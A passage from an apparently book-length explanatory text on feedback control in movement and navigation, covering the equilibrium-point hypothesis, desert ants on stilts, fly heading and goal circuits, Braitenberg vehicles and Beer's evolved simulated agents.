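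Hinder and Milner's *Investigating schemes for control of human movement* mentions a second, unpublished experiment in which people reached in several directions while a motor assisted them. In most directions they stiffened the arm by tensing opposing muscles, and they still reached the target when the motor stopped helping. In forward reaches, where they tensed these muscles least, several people turned back and stopped closer to the start than to the target. The arm thus behaved like the spring in the hypothesis when it was stiff, but depended on the forces the brain had planned when it was slacker.

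### Letting go in two steps

In another test, Norouzi-Gheidari and Archambault (2010), in *Absence of equifinality of hand position in a double-step unloading task*, asked 14 people to hold a handle against a steady force. The force then dropped suddenly, and the hand sprang away before the person could respond voluntarily. The force fell in either one step or two but ended at the same level, so a spring with fixed settings should have come to rest in the same place.

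When the two drops in force came less than 100 milliseconds apart, the hand stopped where it did after a single drop. With longer gaps, it stopped short of that point. The opposing muscles also tensed more in the two-step trials. Norouzi-Gheidari and Archambault suggest that the disturbance itself stiffens the joint through reflexes, so the second drop would act on a stiffer arm, which moves less far.

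This explanation is compatible with both sides, since the arm could still be settling at a balance point even though a disturbance would change the springs during the movement. It also weakens equifinality as a test, because if a disturbance can alter the spring settings, a miss does not show that there was no balance point. Unless someone measures the settings independently, a defender of the balance-point account can always say that they changed.

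### How the defenders answered

Feldman (2011), in *Space and time in the context of equilibrium-point theory*, wrote that earlier claims to have rejected the theory rested on false premises about how it treats basic physiology. *The equilibrium point hypothesis is still doing fine* replied with data from rapid movements in which the inertia of the load changed unexpectedly. Extra inertia changes m in the equation above, and that term also drops out when the arm stops. The paper concludes that the results support the hypothesis over models in which the brain plans turning forces.

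Researchers also disagreed about the path of the balance point. In 1996 Hiroaki Gomi and Mitsuo Kawato measured how stiff the arm was during reaches and calculated where its balance point must have been at each moment. The calculated path was complicated, with the balance point running ahead of the hand and then falling behind it. If the brain has to plan such a path, the hypothesis no longer saves it much work. Paul Gribble and David Ostry replied with simulations that used a more realistic model of muscle, in which a balance point moving steadily to the target produced much the same hand movements. *Equilibrium Point Control Cannot be Refuted by Experimental Reconstruction* also defends the hypothesis, on the grounds that the calculated path depends on the simple model of springs and dampers used to calculate it.

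The defenders have the stronger argument here. But their success with simulated paths does not explain why the wrist stopped short, because Hinder's test does not require estimating the path.

### The 2026 review

Mangalam and Stergiou list ten assumptions of the hypothesis and the evidence against each. For example, people who reach against a new sideways force need 20 to 100 attempts to adapt, and a changed balance point does not explain how this learning carries over to other movements. Reflexes that begin 50 to 100 milliseconds after a push can also reverse direction depending on what the person has been told to do, so the brain must be adjusting them to the goal. Mangalam and Stergiou conclude that the hypothesis is a useful rule of thumb for slow movements or single joints but inadequate as a general theory.

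Mangalam and Stergiou's main objection is that the hypothesis does not explain what chooses λ. When a person reaches for a cup behind a bottle, something has to find a suitable posture, plan a way around the bottle and time the change in dozens of thresholds. They call this unexplained chooser a homunculus, a little man in the head who already has the abilities the theory should explain.

This is a strong objection to a complete theory of movement, but it does not show that the arm fails to settle at a balance point once something has chosen one. Likewise, a thermostat regulates a room's temperature even though a person sets the dial. Some of the review's other objections are weaker. It criticizes the idea that the brain specifies an end point once and then waits, but Bizzi's monkey experiments had already shown in 1984 that the balance point moves gradually. It also faults the λ-model for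 ignoring how a muscle's force depends on its speed, but the equations it gives for the model include speed.

Neither Feldman nor Mark Latash, another leading defender, seems to have published a reply. *Useful and Useless Misnomers in Motor Control* (2025) gives the defenders' position shortly before the review. It treats this kind of threshold control as the only theory of movement built on laws of nature.

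Two later papers bear on the dispute. *Lambda-Hold Control* (2026) shows how the thresholds could be set, at least in a simulated body. A program learns by trial and error to set them for 90 muscles, and one reflex rule, with the same strengths for every muscle, then controls the muscles' activity. The paper shows that this arrangement can work but doesn't claim that the brain uses it. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026), however, notes that models of nerves and muscles with no equilibrium-point mechanism can also turn a steady command into organized activity in opposing muscles, the pattern that the λ-model explains. A match between the hypothesis and the muscle recordings is therefore weak evidence that the nervous system works this way.

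### Choosing the end and getting there

The monkeys without feeling in the arm could see the light, so a false light would have sent the arm to the wrong place. They had no sense of the arm's position that could be falsified in the same way. The brain may therefore choose the end point while the arm moves there passively, much as a person chooses where to put a bowl and lets a ball roll to the bottom. Whether the system senses what it is doing depends on whether "the system" means the whole animal or only its arm.

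The reverse may also happen, with the movement determining the end point. *Postural control of arm and fingers through integration of movement commands* reports that when monkeys bent a finger, the commands that held it still afterward followed the running total of the commands that had moved it there. In people, the experimenters used training to change the commands for a reach, then slowly pushed the hand while it was holding still and measured its resistance. The hand resisted like a spring, but its balance point had shifted along with the reach commands.

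A choice made without sensing the arm can also go wrong and stay wrong. Polit and Bizzi moved the monkeys' apparatus to shift the elbow relative to the body, so that pointing at each light required a different elbow angle. The intact monkeys soon adjusted, but the monkeys without feeling in the arm kept missing.

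## Ants on stilts and flies with a compass: feeding an animal a false reading

Polit and Bizzi's monkeys missed because they could not sense where the arm was. An animal with working senses can also miss if an experimenter gives it a false reading, and the size and direction of the miss then show what it was relying on.

The best-known demonstration uses *Cataglyphis fortis*, an ant that forages on the salt pans of North Africa. These ants may wander more than 10,000 body lengths from the nest, according to *Two distance memories in desert ants*. An ant takes a winding path out, but once it has found food it runs home in a straight line, often across ground without landmarks. It does this by path integration, tracking the direction and length of each stretch it walks and combining them into a home vector, the direction and distance from its present position to the nest. It gets its directions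 from the sun and the polarized light of the sky, but for a long time nobody knew how it measured distance.

One proposal was that desert ants judge distance by effort, but they judge it just as accurately when carrying loads. Honeybees use the movement of the scene past their eyes, but desert ants hardly do. *Walking on inclines* reports that they ignore movement seen to the side and give movement seen below them a weight of less than 10 percent. They also judge distance correctly in complete darkness. The remaining idea, which dates from 1904 and had gone untested for a century, was that ants judge distance by their own steps.

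### Ants on stilts

In 2006 the biologists Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf published the test. They trained ants to walk along a straight channel from the nest to a feeder 10 meters away, then caught them at the feeder. They glued pig bristles to some ants' legs as stilts and cut other ants' legs off partway down, leaving stumps. Each ant then took a piece of food and started for home in a second, longer channel parallel to the first. An ant in such a channel runs steadily until it has covered the distance to the nest, then makes a U-turn and paces back and forth looking for the entrance. The middle of this search marks where the ant expected the nest to be.

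Ants with normal legs searched around a point 10.20 meters from where they had started. The ants on stilts went too far and searched around 15.30 meters. The ants on stumps stopped short, at 5.75 meters. These are medians for groups of 25 ants.

The experimenters then returned the altered ants to the nest and waited for them to walk to the feeder again, this time on stilts or stumps. On the way home, the ants on stilts searched for the nest at around 10.55 meters and the ants on stumps at around 10.25 meters, much the same as normal ants.

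Both results follow if an ant runs home for as many strides as it took on the way out. For a feeder at distance D, it then covers

D × (stride length going home) / (stride length going out)

The error cancels when the ant makes the whole trip on the same legs, because its stride is the same length both ways, but it remains when the ant's legs change at the feeder. In films of other ants, the average stride was 13.0 millimeters on normal legs, 14.8 on stilts and 8.6 on stumps. Given the normal ants' 10.2 meters, the formula predicts about 11.6 meters on stilts and 6.7 on stumps.

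The ants on stumps came fairly close to this prediction, but the ants on stilts ran almost 4 meters past it. Wittlinger and his colleagues point out that ants take longer strides when they run faster, and calculate that a speed of 0.48 meters per second on stilts would raise the prediction to 14.25 meters, close to the result. But they had timed the ants on stilts at an average of 0.29 meters per second, slightly slower than normal ants. The experiment is strong evidence that ants use their steps to measure distance, but weaker evidence that they rely only on the total number of strides.

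The second test is similar to the room with the faulty thermometer. If someone sets the dial to a number taken from an accurate thermometer, the room settles at the wrong temperature. If they take the number from the faulty one on a day when the room is comfortable, the same fault affects both values and the room settles at the right temperature. Likewise, the ant sets its reference value on the outward trip with the same legs that will measure the trip home.

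### The ant that someone carried

An older test leaves the ant's legs alone and moves the ant. Suppose an experimenter catches an ant at a feeder 10 meters south of its nest and carries it 50 meters east before letting it go. The ant runs 10 meters north and starts searching there, 50 meters east of the real nest. The ride in the experimenter's container adds nothing to the home vector, because the ant takes no steps and cannot see the sky. (The stilts experiment relied on this too, since there was no nest in the second channel.)

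An ant on stilts misjudges distance, and an ant that has been carried to a new place still has the reading from its old one. Both ants walk until their home vector runs out, whether or not the nest is there.

A ball moved to a different spot in a bowl still rolls to the bottom, but an ant doesn't correct for being carried to a new place. The ball therefore does better on Nagel's test of persistence. The ant's failure is more informative, though, because no bowl could make a ball roll to where the bottom would have been.

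*Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert ants* explains that small errors in the compass, the odometer or the adding-up can leave even an undisturbed ant some way from its nest, a tiny hole in the ground. The ant then stops following its home vector and searches for the nest.

Neither experiment shows that the ant senses its steps on the way home. An ant that only issued commands for a stored number of steps, with no feedback from its legs, would still overshoot on stilts and miss the nest after a ride. The stored number has to come from some measure of the outward trip, but the return could run without feedback. To find out whether an animal uses a reading while it moves, an experimenter has to change the reading during the movement and see whether the animal responds. This is possible in fruit flies, where the experimenter can also watch the reading.

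### A compass made of neurons

In these experiments the fly is glued in place under a microscope and walks on a small foam ball that floats on air. A curved screen around it shows a bright vertical bar. When the fly turns left on the ball, the bar moves to the right, as the sun or any other distant landmark would. The flies carry a gene for a protein that glows more brightly in active neurons, so the microscope shows which parts of the brain are active.

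In *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration* (2015), Seelig and Jayaraman used this method to describe a group of neurons whose branches fill a ring-shaped structure in the middle of the fly's brain. One patch of the ring is active at a time, and this "bump" moves around the ring as the fly turns, so its position indicates the fly's heading. The bump follows the landmark when there is one and the fly's own movements in the dark. If neither gives any information, it stays where it is. The zero point is arbitrary, so when two flies face the bar, the bump may be at the top of the ring in one and at the bottom in the other.

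Theorists proposed the ring attractor long before anyone found one. In this network, neurons that stand for similar headings excite each other, while inhibition spreads around the whole ring. Activity that starts out scattered or in two places soon collapses into a single bump. Artificial networks that store memories also settle into stable patterns, but those patterns are separate from one another, whereas the bump can rest anywhere on the ring. It resembles a marble in a level circular gutter, which rolls back down after a push up the side but stays wherever it stops along the gutter.

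Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, tested whether the fly's ring works like this. They used flies whose ring neurons respond to laser light and lit a spot away from the existing bump. A new bump formed there as the old one faded. When they turned the laser off, the new bump stayed for several seconds or slowly drifted away instead of returning to the old place. When they lit two spots at once, a strong enough light on one always suppressed the bump at the other, which showed that the neurons compete.

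In the dark, the bump drifted gradually, as it would if neighboring neurons excited each other. If the neurons simply competed and the strongest won, the bump should sometimes vanish and reappear at a distant point. Kim and colleagues also compared two versions of the ring, one with excitation only between near neighbors and one with broad interactions. In the broad version, a bump should need a stronger push to jump 180 degrees than 90. The laser power needed did not differ significantly, which favors the narrow version.

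If ψ is the bump's position, its motion in the dark is roughly

ψ′ = the fly's turning rate, as its nervous system registers it

According to *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, a second group of neurons provides this signal and moves the bump around the ring. Unlike the equation for the shed or the thermostat, the equation here has no resting point. A push moves the bump, and the ring does not bring it back. The ring is therefore an attractor without a goal. It keeps the bump's shape stable, so there is always exactly one heading, but it does not determine which heading.

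### A second bump for the goal

A hungry fly in a warm arena will often walk for hundreds of body lengths at a fixed angle to the bar. The angle differs from fly to fly and seems arbitrary. To hold its angle, something in the fly must keep track of it.

Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, looked for this in FC2 neurons, which also carry a bump of activity, in a nearby structure called the fan-shaped body. While a fly walks straight, its heading and its goal are the same, so both bumps stay still and cannot be told apart. The experimenters separated them by suddenly moving the bar 90 degrees and holding it there for two seconds, so that the fly saw what it would have seen if it had turned.

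The heading bump moved by about 90 degrees along with the view, in 14 trials with 5 flies. The FC2 bump did not measurably move on average, in 17 trials with 7 flies. Once the bar responded to the fly again, the fly turned until the bar was back at the old angle. Mussells Pires and colleagues analyzed only trials in which the fly made this correction, reasoning that its goal must then have stayed the same. This is sensible, but the result therefore describes flies that were holding a course at the time.

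The experimenters next moved the bump of FC2 activity directly. In 16 flies, a laser alternately activated two places about half the width of the fan-shaped body apart, which should correspond to headings about 180 degrees apart. The flies alternated between two headings that differed by 166 degrees on average. In control flies, whose FC2 neurons did not respond to the laser, the two sets of headings overlapped much more. Activating FC2 neurons is like turning the dial on a thermostat, since it changes the reference value but not the reading.

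The headings that went with a given laser position differed between flies, as one would expect if each fly records its goal in the same arbitrary units as its heading. An odd scale doesn't matter as long as the reading and the reference value share it, as with the ants that walked both ways on stilts.

In some recordings, the bump of activity in FC2 neurons drifted while the fly's longer-term course seemed unchanged, so FC2 may pass the goal on without storing it. The memory itself could lie in the strength of connections between neurons, which this kind of imaging doesn't show.

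### How adding two signals makes a comparison

A third group, the 24 neurons called PFL3, receives both signals. Each neuron responds most strongly to one heading and one goal direction, and sends its output to the left or the right side of a region that controls walking. Mussells Pires and colleagues could describe a neuron's firing well by adding its two inputs and putting the sum through a curve that bends upward.

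The bend is essential. If the neurons merely added, their total would say nothing about whether heading and goal agree, because for every neuron that got more from either signal another would get less. To see what the curve does, suppose it is simple squaring. If a neuron's heading input is a and its goal input is b, then

(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab

Over the whole group, the a² terms and the b² terms each add up to the same amount whichever way the fly faces. The total of the 2ab terms varies as the cosine of the angle between the two bumps, so it is largest when the neurons with strong heading input also have strong goal input. The real curve isn't exactly a square, but it has a similar effect. Recordings by Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, suggest that the curve arises where a cell's voltage is converted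 into firing. The goal changed how strongly a cell's firing rate responded to heading, but not how strongly its voltage did.

The wiring also shifts the heading signal in opposite directions for the left and right neurons. As a result, the right-hand group is most active when the fly faces about 70 degrees to the left of its goal, and the left-hand group when it faces about 70 degrees to the right. Let H be the heading and G the goal, both measured clockwise. Apart from a constant that both groups share, their activity is

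right = cos(G − H − 70°)

left = cos(G − H + 70°)

and the difference between them is

right − left = 2 sin 70° × sin(G − H)

The fly turns toward the more active side, so its rate of turning is, in the simplest form,

H′ = k sin(G − H)

where k is the fastest turn. Suppose that the goal is at 45 degrees, the fly is heading for 75, and k is 100 degrees per second. The sine of −30 degrees is −0.5, so the fly turns left at 50 degrees per second. By the time it has reached 55 degrees, it is turning at only about 17, and at 45 it stops.

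In measurements, differences in activity between the two sides came about a tenth of a second before the corresponding turns. Activating the PFL3 neurons on one side made flies turn to that side, while activating a similar-looking group, PFL1, did not.

A pendulum in thick syrup obeys the same equation as the fly's steering, with its angle from the vertical in place of H − G, so someone with only a record of H could not tell the fly from the pendulum. Both have a stable resting point and an unstable one directly opposite. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, a detailed map of the fly's wiring, had already led to the prediction that a fly steering this way would have both points.

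Under this rule, a fly facing 150 degrees from its goal would turn no faster than one facing 30 degrees away, and a fly facing exactly the wrong way would not turn at all. Westeinde and colleagues found that real flies turned fast when facing away from their goal, and that moving the bar by 180 degrees produced turns at least as fast as moving it by 90. They attribute this to another group of cells, PFL2, which is most active when the fly faces away from its goal. Activating these cells made flies turn in unpredictable directions, and flies that were walking forward began to step backward. The cells seem to strengthen steering without choosing a side. A fly that always steered so strongly would overshoot its goal and swing from side to side, much as Maxwell's over-strong throttles did.

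### A false heading put straight into the brain

Moving the bar is a kind of false-input test, but because only the bar defines direction in the fly's artificial world, one could argue that moving it changes the fly's real heading there. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* (2025) describes a more direct test, which repeats and extends earlier work. The experimenters activated neurons that push the heading bump, making it jump to a new place on the ring although the fly had not turned.

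The flies soon turned, typically in the direction that brought the bump back by the shorter way. A clockwise jump of the bump led to a right turn, which moves the bump counterclockwise, and a counterclockwise jump led to a left turn. In 40 percent of trials the turn brought the bump back to where it had been, so the fly had turned off its course to correct an error that existed only in its brain. A neuron that carries steering commands out of the brain, recorded on the left side, fired a burst just before many of the left turns but not before right turns.

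The fly's reading changed while it was walking, and the fly acted on the change. The stilt experiment left open whether an ant would do the same.

The fly also has the kind of comparator that Watt's governor lacks. The reading and the reference value are in separate groups of neurons, and experimenters can change either one without changing the other. A third group, the PFL3 neurons, produces a signal that depends on the difference. The subtraction happens between the left and right groups of PFL3 neurons, not within any single neuron, but together they are still a distinct part of the brain that compares the two values.

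Damage to the comparator has about the expected effect. Mussells Pires and colleagues let flies learn the direction of a wind and then turned the wind off. Flies could keep heading in the remembered direction for minutes, and some could do so for all six directions in turn. Blocking the output of roughly 10 of the 24 PFL3 neurons reduced the number of directions flies could hold by between 0.55 and 1.33 on average, in line with simulations of the same loss.

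### Other insects and other goals

Monarch butterflies seem to have a similar arrangement. Beetz, Kraus and el Jundi (2023), in *Neural representation of goal direction in the monarch butterfly brain*, recorded neurons in tethered butterflies as they flew and held a course relative to an artificial sun. Some neurons followed the butterfly's chosen direction and kept their tuning when disturbing the compass changed the insect's heading.

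*Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex* describes how the steering circuit could also take an ant home. If the goal direction always matches the direction of the home vector, the circuit keeps the ant pointed at the nest, and the ant arrives where the vector reaches zero. An ant that ran past this point would find the vector pointing backward and turn around. On this account, the ants on stilts kept correcting their course toward the wrong place. The model shows that the fly's circuit would be enough for path integration, but the recordings that would confirm this in a running ant are much harder to make.

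More recent work is about where goals come from. Flies tracking an odor plume often leave it and return. *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* reports that FC2 neurons signal the direction of the plume's edge before the fly returns. It proposes that the fly stores one direction when it enters the plume and another when it leaves, then recalls whichever it needs. The fly would then set its own reference value, which Yin thought distinguished organisms from machines. The proposal that particular connections between neurons store these directions still needs a direct test.

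Another model, in *Scanning and active sampling behaviours emerge from conserved insect neural circuits*, extends the circuit to the moments when an insect stops and looks around. The simulated insect makes larger corrective turns the further it is turned away from its goal, as ants and flies do. The model produces these turns without PFL2 neurons, by shifting the left and right groups further apart. Since different wiring can produce similar steering, the match with behavior doesn't establish which wiring a given insect has.

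### When a false reading changes nothing

Blocking one sense may have no effect because another has taken over. Ants have two odometers, one driven by strides and one by movement seen below them. An ant that runs the right distance with the lower half of its eyes covered may still normally use what it sees, since its strides alone are enough to measure the distance. *Two distance memories in desert ants* notes that nobody can switch off the stride odometer while the ant is walking. To find what the weaker sense contributes, an experimenter has to make the two disagree and look for a small shift in the distance the ant runs.

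A false reading also tests for control only if the animal is controlling its heading at the time, and it may not be. Westeinde and colleagues moved the bar by 90 degrees 701 times while recording from PFL2 and PFL3 cells. The fly had been holding a steady course and returned to within 30 degrees of it in the next ten seconds in only 157 cases. For jumps of 180 degrees, with a looser limit of 60 degrees, the count was 91 out of 624. The cells' voltage changed more in these cases than when a wandering fly ignored the jump, which suggests that the brain can turn the strength of its steering up or down.

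A reading can reach the steering neurons without any visible effect. The 2025 experiments on walking flies also used light to produce a false smell on one side of the head. The neuron that carries steering commands responded about as strongly when the fly stood still as when it walked, even though the standing fly's legs showed no response.

Finally, a movement may run without feedback. A false reading during a snake's strike comes too late to change its course, although the same reading a moment earlier would have sent the strike elsewhere. The timing of the false input therefore matters as much as its size, and a null result at one moment is weak evidence about the effect at another.

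### When a false reading works but there is no comparator

The walking flies turned toward the side where the false smell seemed to be. When the experimenters produced false heat instead, the flies turned away from it. Both responses show that the fly acts on a reading. Neither requires the fly to store a heading or compare one with its present heading, because a rule such as "turn toward the stronger smell" is enough.

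A fly can face into wind from direction W by turning at a rate k sin(W − H), where H is its heading. This rule has the same form as the one for steering toward a stored goal, but the fly doesn't have to work out W − H, because that angle is the direction from which the air reaches its body. If the wind is on its left, it turns left. Once the wind has stopped and the fly has to steer by a remembered direction G, nothing reaching its body gives the angle to the goal, so its brain has to hold G and H separately and combine them.

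Mussells Pires and colleagues tested this by silencing the ring neurons that hold the heading. The flies still turned into the wind while it blew, but did not keep to its direction once it stopped. *A neural circuit for wind-guided olfactory navigation* makes the same distinction between goals the animal senses continuously, which it can reach by a chain of reflexes, and remembered goals, which it can reach only if it has stored them.

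A fly might walk straight toward a bar because its stored goal happens to be the direction of the bar, or because it simply turns toward whatever stands out. According to *Innate visual attraction before, during and after escape from adverse substrates* (2025), a study of carpenter ants, flies with a disturbed heading ring can no longer keep a chosen angle to a bar but can still head straight for one. The same paper describes wood ants that had learned to walk at an angle to a landmark, then went back to walking straight at it after damage to the central complex, the part of the brain that contains the ring and the fan-shaped body. Moving the landmark would have turned the ants both before and after the damage, so that test alone could not have shown that they had lost anything.

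## Evolved simulated agents: finding a target through body and world

A machine can follow a rule like "turn toward the stronger smell" with two sensors, two motors and two wires. The brain researcher Valentino Braitenberg described such machines in his 1984 book *Vehicles*, a series of thought experiments about how little wiring it takes to produce behavior that looks purposeful.

One vehicle has a light sensor on each side of its front and a motor-driven wheel on each side of its back. The left sensor drives the right wheel and the right sensor drives the left wheel, and more light means more speed. If a lamp stands to the left, the left sensor receives more light, so the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings left, toward the lamp. Let L and R be the two readings, and suppose that each wheel's speed is c times the reading that drives it. The vehicle then turns left at the rate

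c(L − R)/w

where w is the distance between the wheels. With the wheels 10 centimeters apart and rolling at 12 and 10 centimeters per second, it turns at 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, per second. When the lamp is straight ahead the readings match and the vehicle drives straight. No part of it stores where the lamp is or what reading it should reach.

L − R is itself a comparison, and the vehicle's body does the subtracting, because the difference between its two wheel speeds determines how it turns. But both values are sensed, so there is no reference value for a comparator to use. One could call zero the reference value for the difference, but no part of the vehicle holds that zero, just as no part of Watt's governor holds the desired speed.

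The vehicle does act on its readings. Suppose its sensors point 45 degrees to either side, each reading is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the sensor and the lamp, and a filter over the left sensor blocks a fifth of the light. The readings now match when the lamp is about 6 degrees to the left of straight ahead, so the vehicle heads a little to the right of it. As the vehicle moves, the lamp drifts further to its left, so it keeps turning left and reaches the lamp along a curve. The false reading changes the vehicle's heading in the predicted direction but doesn't stop it from reaching the lamp, so an experimenter who recorded only where it ended up would wrongly conclude that the sensors didn't matter.

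### Evolving a controller

Tracing the two wires of Braitenberg's vehicle is enough to see why it works. The cognitive scientist Randall Beer studies behavior whose mechanism nobody designed. He chooses a simulated body, its surroundings and the layout of a small network, and leaves the strengths of the connections to artificial evolution. A program starts with random networks, scores each by how well its body does some task, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations. Beer has all of the winner's equations, and he analyzes them to find out why they produce the behavior.

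The networks are continuous-time recurrent neural networks. "Recurrent" means that signals can travel in loops. Fitzpatrick, in *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, rebuilt one of Beer's agents and gives the rule for each neuron as

τᵢyᵢ′ = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(gⱼ(yⱼ + θⱼ)) + Iᵢ

σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here yᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and yᵢ′ is its rate of change. A larger time constant τᵢ makes the neuron respond more slowly. Σⱼ is the sum over all neurons j that connect to neuron i, and wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from j to i, which can be negative. The bias θⱼ shifts the level at which neuron j becomes active, and the gain gⱼ sets how sharply its output rises around that level. The function σ keeps every output between 0 and 1. Iᵢ is the signal from a sensor, which is zero for neurons without one.

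If all of a neuron's inputs stay constant, the last two terms add up to a fixed number, and the neuron drifts passively toward that number, its resting point, just as the shed drifts toward the air temperature. The interesting behavior comes from neurons that keep changing one another's resting points while the body keeps changing what the sensors pick up.

### Circles and diamonds

Beer's best-known agent, from 2003, moves left and right along the floor of a flat, vertical world while an object falls toward it. It must catch circles by moving beneath them and avoid diamonds by moving aside. Seven sensors point upward along separate rays, and each responds to the distance at which its ray meets the object. Zednik (2011) sets out the whole simulation in 16 equations. Fourteen describe the neurons: seven sensory neurons, five interneurons that all connect to one another, and two motor neurons.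 Another sets the agent's horizontal speed to 5 times the difference between the motor neurons' outputs, and the last sets the object's falling speed to 3.

The evolved agent tells the shapes apart in a way Beer had not planned. As the object falls, the agent moves from side to side beneath it several times before settling under it or off to one side. This scanning is not obvious from the equations.

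To explain it, Beer treated the agent and its surroundings as two systems that continuously affect each other. The object's position relative to the agent determines what the sensors pick up, which influences how the agent moves, and this movement changes the relative position. For each relative position, Beer worked out how fast and in which direction the agent would end up moving if the sensory input stayed constant long enough for the network to settle. This gave him a map of where the agent would settle into moving toward the object, where it would settle into moving away, and where it could do either.

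Then he drew the agent's actual paths on the map. An agent moving away from the object often crossed a region where the settled movement was toward it, but reversed only if it stayed there long enough for its speed to catch up. Otherwise it overshot the region. The scanning is a sequence of these overshoots and reversals.

A simplified version shows why the delay matters. Let x be the horizontal distance from the object and v the agent's velocity. Suppose that the network would settle at a velocity of −kx, which always points toward the object, but takes a time of about τ to get there:

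x′ = v

τv′ = −kx − v

With the object held still relative to the agent, v moves smoothly to −kx and stays there, so an analysis of the network alone would find a single attractor and no oscillation. Combining the two equations gives

τx″ + x′ + kx = 0

which is the equation of a damped pendulum making small swings. The agent overshoots if 4kτ is greater than 1. With k at 0.5, a network with a τ of 0.25 brings the agent straight in, but one with a τ of 2 makes it swing back and forth under the object. The swinging also depends on the body, because motors that are twice as strong double k. (Zednik writes that a high τ lets the agent reach its settled velocity quickly, but in these equations a high τ slows it down.)

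Attractors are where the network would settle if its input stayed constant. When the agent moves, its input changes, so the attractor shifts before the network reaches it. The same network could therefore behave differently in a faster body or under a faster object, even though its attractors for any given input would be the same. In *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, Beer concludes that the proper unit of analysis is the whole system of brain, body and environment.

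Beer tested the map by changing it. When he shrank a region in the middle, the agent avoided objects more often, including some it should have caught, and when he enlarged the region, it caught more. Zednik uses this result against van Gelder and Wheeler's claim that a system cannot be explained through its parts if they continuously influence each other. Beer divided the system into parts, which let him predict what an intervention would do. Because one of those parts was the environment, Zednik argues that the mechanism for telling circles from diamonds extends outside the agent's head.

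### Showing one sensor the wrong shape

A simulation allows cleaner false-input tests than any animal does. Fitzpatrick evolved his own agent for the same task, using Beer's specifications for the body and the network. A population of 100 took several thousand generations to produce an agent that performed well. This agent approached both shapes at first, then either stayed with the object or left.

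Every agent Fitzpatrick evolved for this task told the objects apart by width. Beer had suggested that agents might instead distinguish smooth objects from pointed ones. The circles were 30 units across, and the diamonds, with sides of 30, were 42.4 units from corner to corner. When Fitzpatrick changed the sizes for one agent, it avoided a circle 42.4 units wide and caught a diamond 30 units wide. It approached objects about 20 to 30 units wide and avoided narrower and wider ones.

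To find out how the agent measured width, Fitzpatrick first blinded its sensors one at a time. The results were hard to interpret because the agent also needs its sensors to approach the object. So he made one sensor respond as if the object had the opposite shape while the others responded to the real one. Only two of the seven sensors had much effect. When the object started on the agent's right, these were the rightmost sensor and the one just left of center. The periods when these two were active overlapped for a diamond but had a gap between them for a circle. By changing this gap artificially, Fitzpatrick could make the agent do anything from fully approaching an object to fully avoiding it. Replacing each sensor's distance reading with an on/off signal made the agent only slightly worse at catching.

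He also swapped the falling object for one of the other shape at various moments. The agent responded to the new shape only if the swap came early enough. Suddenly changing the activity of interneurons had a similar result. Changing three of the five had little effect at any time, but changing either of the other two at about the time when a swap mattered could make the agent treat a diamond as a circle.

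These experiments show that the agent follows its readings, but they do not reveal a stored width of 30. Each sensory neuron feeds every interneuron, and every interneuron feeds the others, so each interneuron's activity varied with the object's width. Fitzpatrick found where a small disturbance could reverse the outcome, but this does not identify a part that stores the reference width.

The agent shares a weakness with Braitenberg's vehicle. Fitzpatrick's networks are symmetrical and his simulation has no noise, so if an object falls from directly above, nothing makes the agent move one way rather than the other. Braitenberg's vehicle would drive straight on if the lamp were exactly behind it. A slight displacement would make either one turn.

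### Two ways of behaving with one attractor

Braitenberg's vehicle compares the light on its two sides at the same moment. An agent with only one sensor has to move to find out where the light is. In *Monostable controllers for adaptive behaviour*, Buckley, Fine and colleagues had round, one-sensor agents approach a series of lights. Every so often they moved an agent's sensor from the front of its body to the back, or the reverse, without any signal to the agent. The agent's body blocked the light whenever the sensor faced away. The agent could not drive backward, so it needed a different way of steering for each sensor position.

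In 70 evolutionary runs, no network without loops or memory got past the first stage, in which the sensor stayed at the front. Of 50 runs with recurrent networks of four neurons, three succeeded. Buckley and colleagues then cut off the sensory input to these three networks, let them settle, and found that each had two attractors. When the input stopped during a trial, the network settled into one attractor if the sensor was at the front and into the other if it was at the back. The two attractors might therefore appear to be the two ways of steering.

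To test this, Buckley and colleagues repeated the evolution but rejected networks that failed a mathematical condition necessary for having a single attractor. Two of 50 runs succeeded. Without input, each of the two resulting networks settled to a single state from every start that the experimenters tried. The agents still steered in two distinct ways. When the sensor moved, the old way of steering took the agent away from the light, and the unusual pattern of light this produced shifted the network's activity into a different part of the same basin. The new movements then produced bursts of light that kept the activity there. Each way of steering lasted only while the agent kept moving and the light kept shining, and neither was a separate resting state of the network.

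The results were clearer with ten neurons. The unrestricted networks succeeded in 14 of 50 runs, and half of the successful agents stayed in a single basin during the task. The networks that evolved under the condition succeeded in 30 runs, and 27 of the successful agents stayed in a single basin. In a third set of runs, networks that met only part of the condition succeeded 22 times. Restricting the attractors therefore seems to have helped. However, the restricted four-neuron runs also started from much weaker connections, and if the restricted ten-neuron runs did too, that may explain some of the difference.

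An agent whose network has two attractors can remember indefinitely where its sensor is, because the network stays in the same basin even in the dark. An agent with only one attractor loses this memory as its network settles, unless light arrives often enough to keep the network from settling. Buckley and colleagues suggest that some tasks may be "attractor hungry" for this reason, meaning that an agent needs several attractors to do them.

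Both kinds of agent end up near the light from many starting points. But being near the light is not a state of the network, so it would not appear in a list of the network's attractors. In recurrent networks without a body, by contrast, the end states are patterns of the network's own activity.

### A worm that samples as it sweeps its head

The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has a similar problem in real life. It is about a millimeter long, has 302 neurons, and crawls on its side in waves that sweep its head back and forth. It can move up a salt gradient by gradually bending its path toward higher concentrations. Its salt sensors are close together near the tip of its nose, so it has to compare salt levels from one moment to the next, whereas Braitenberg's vehicle compares one side of its path with the other.

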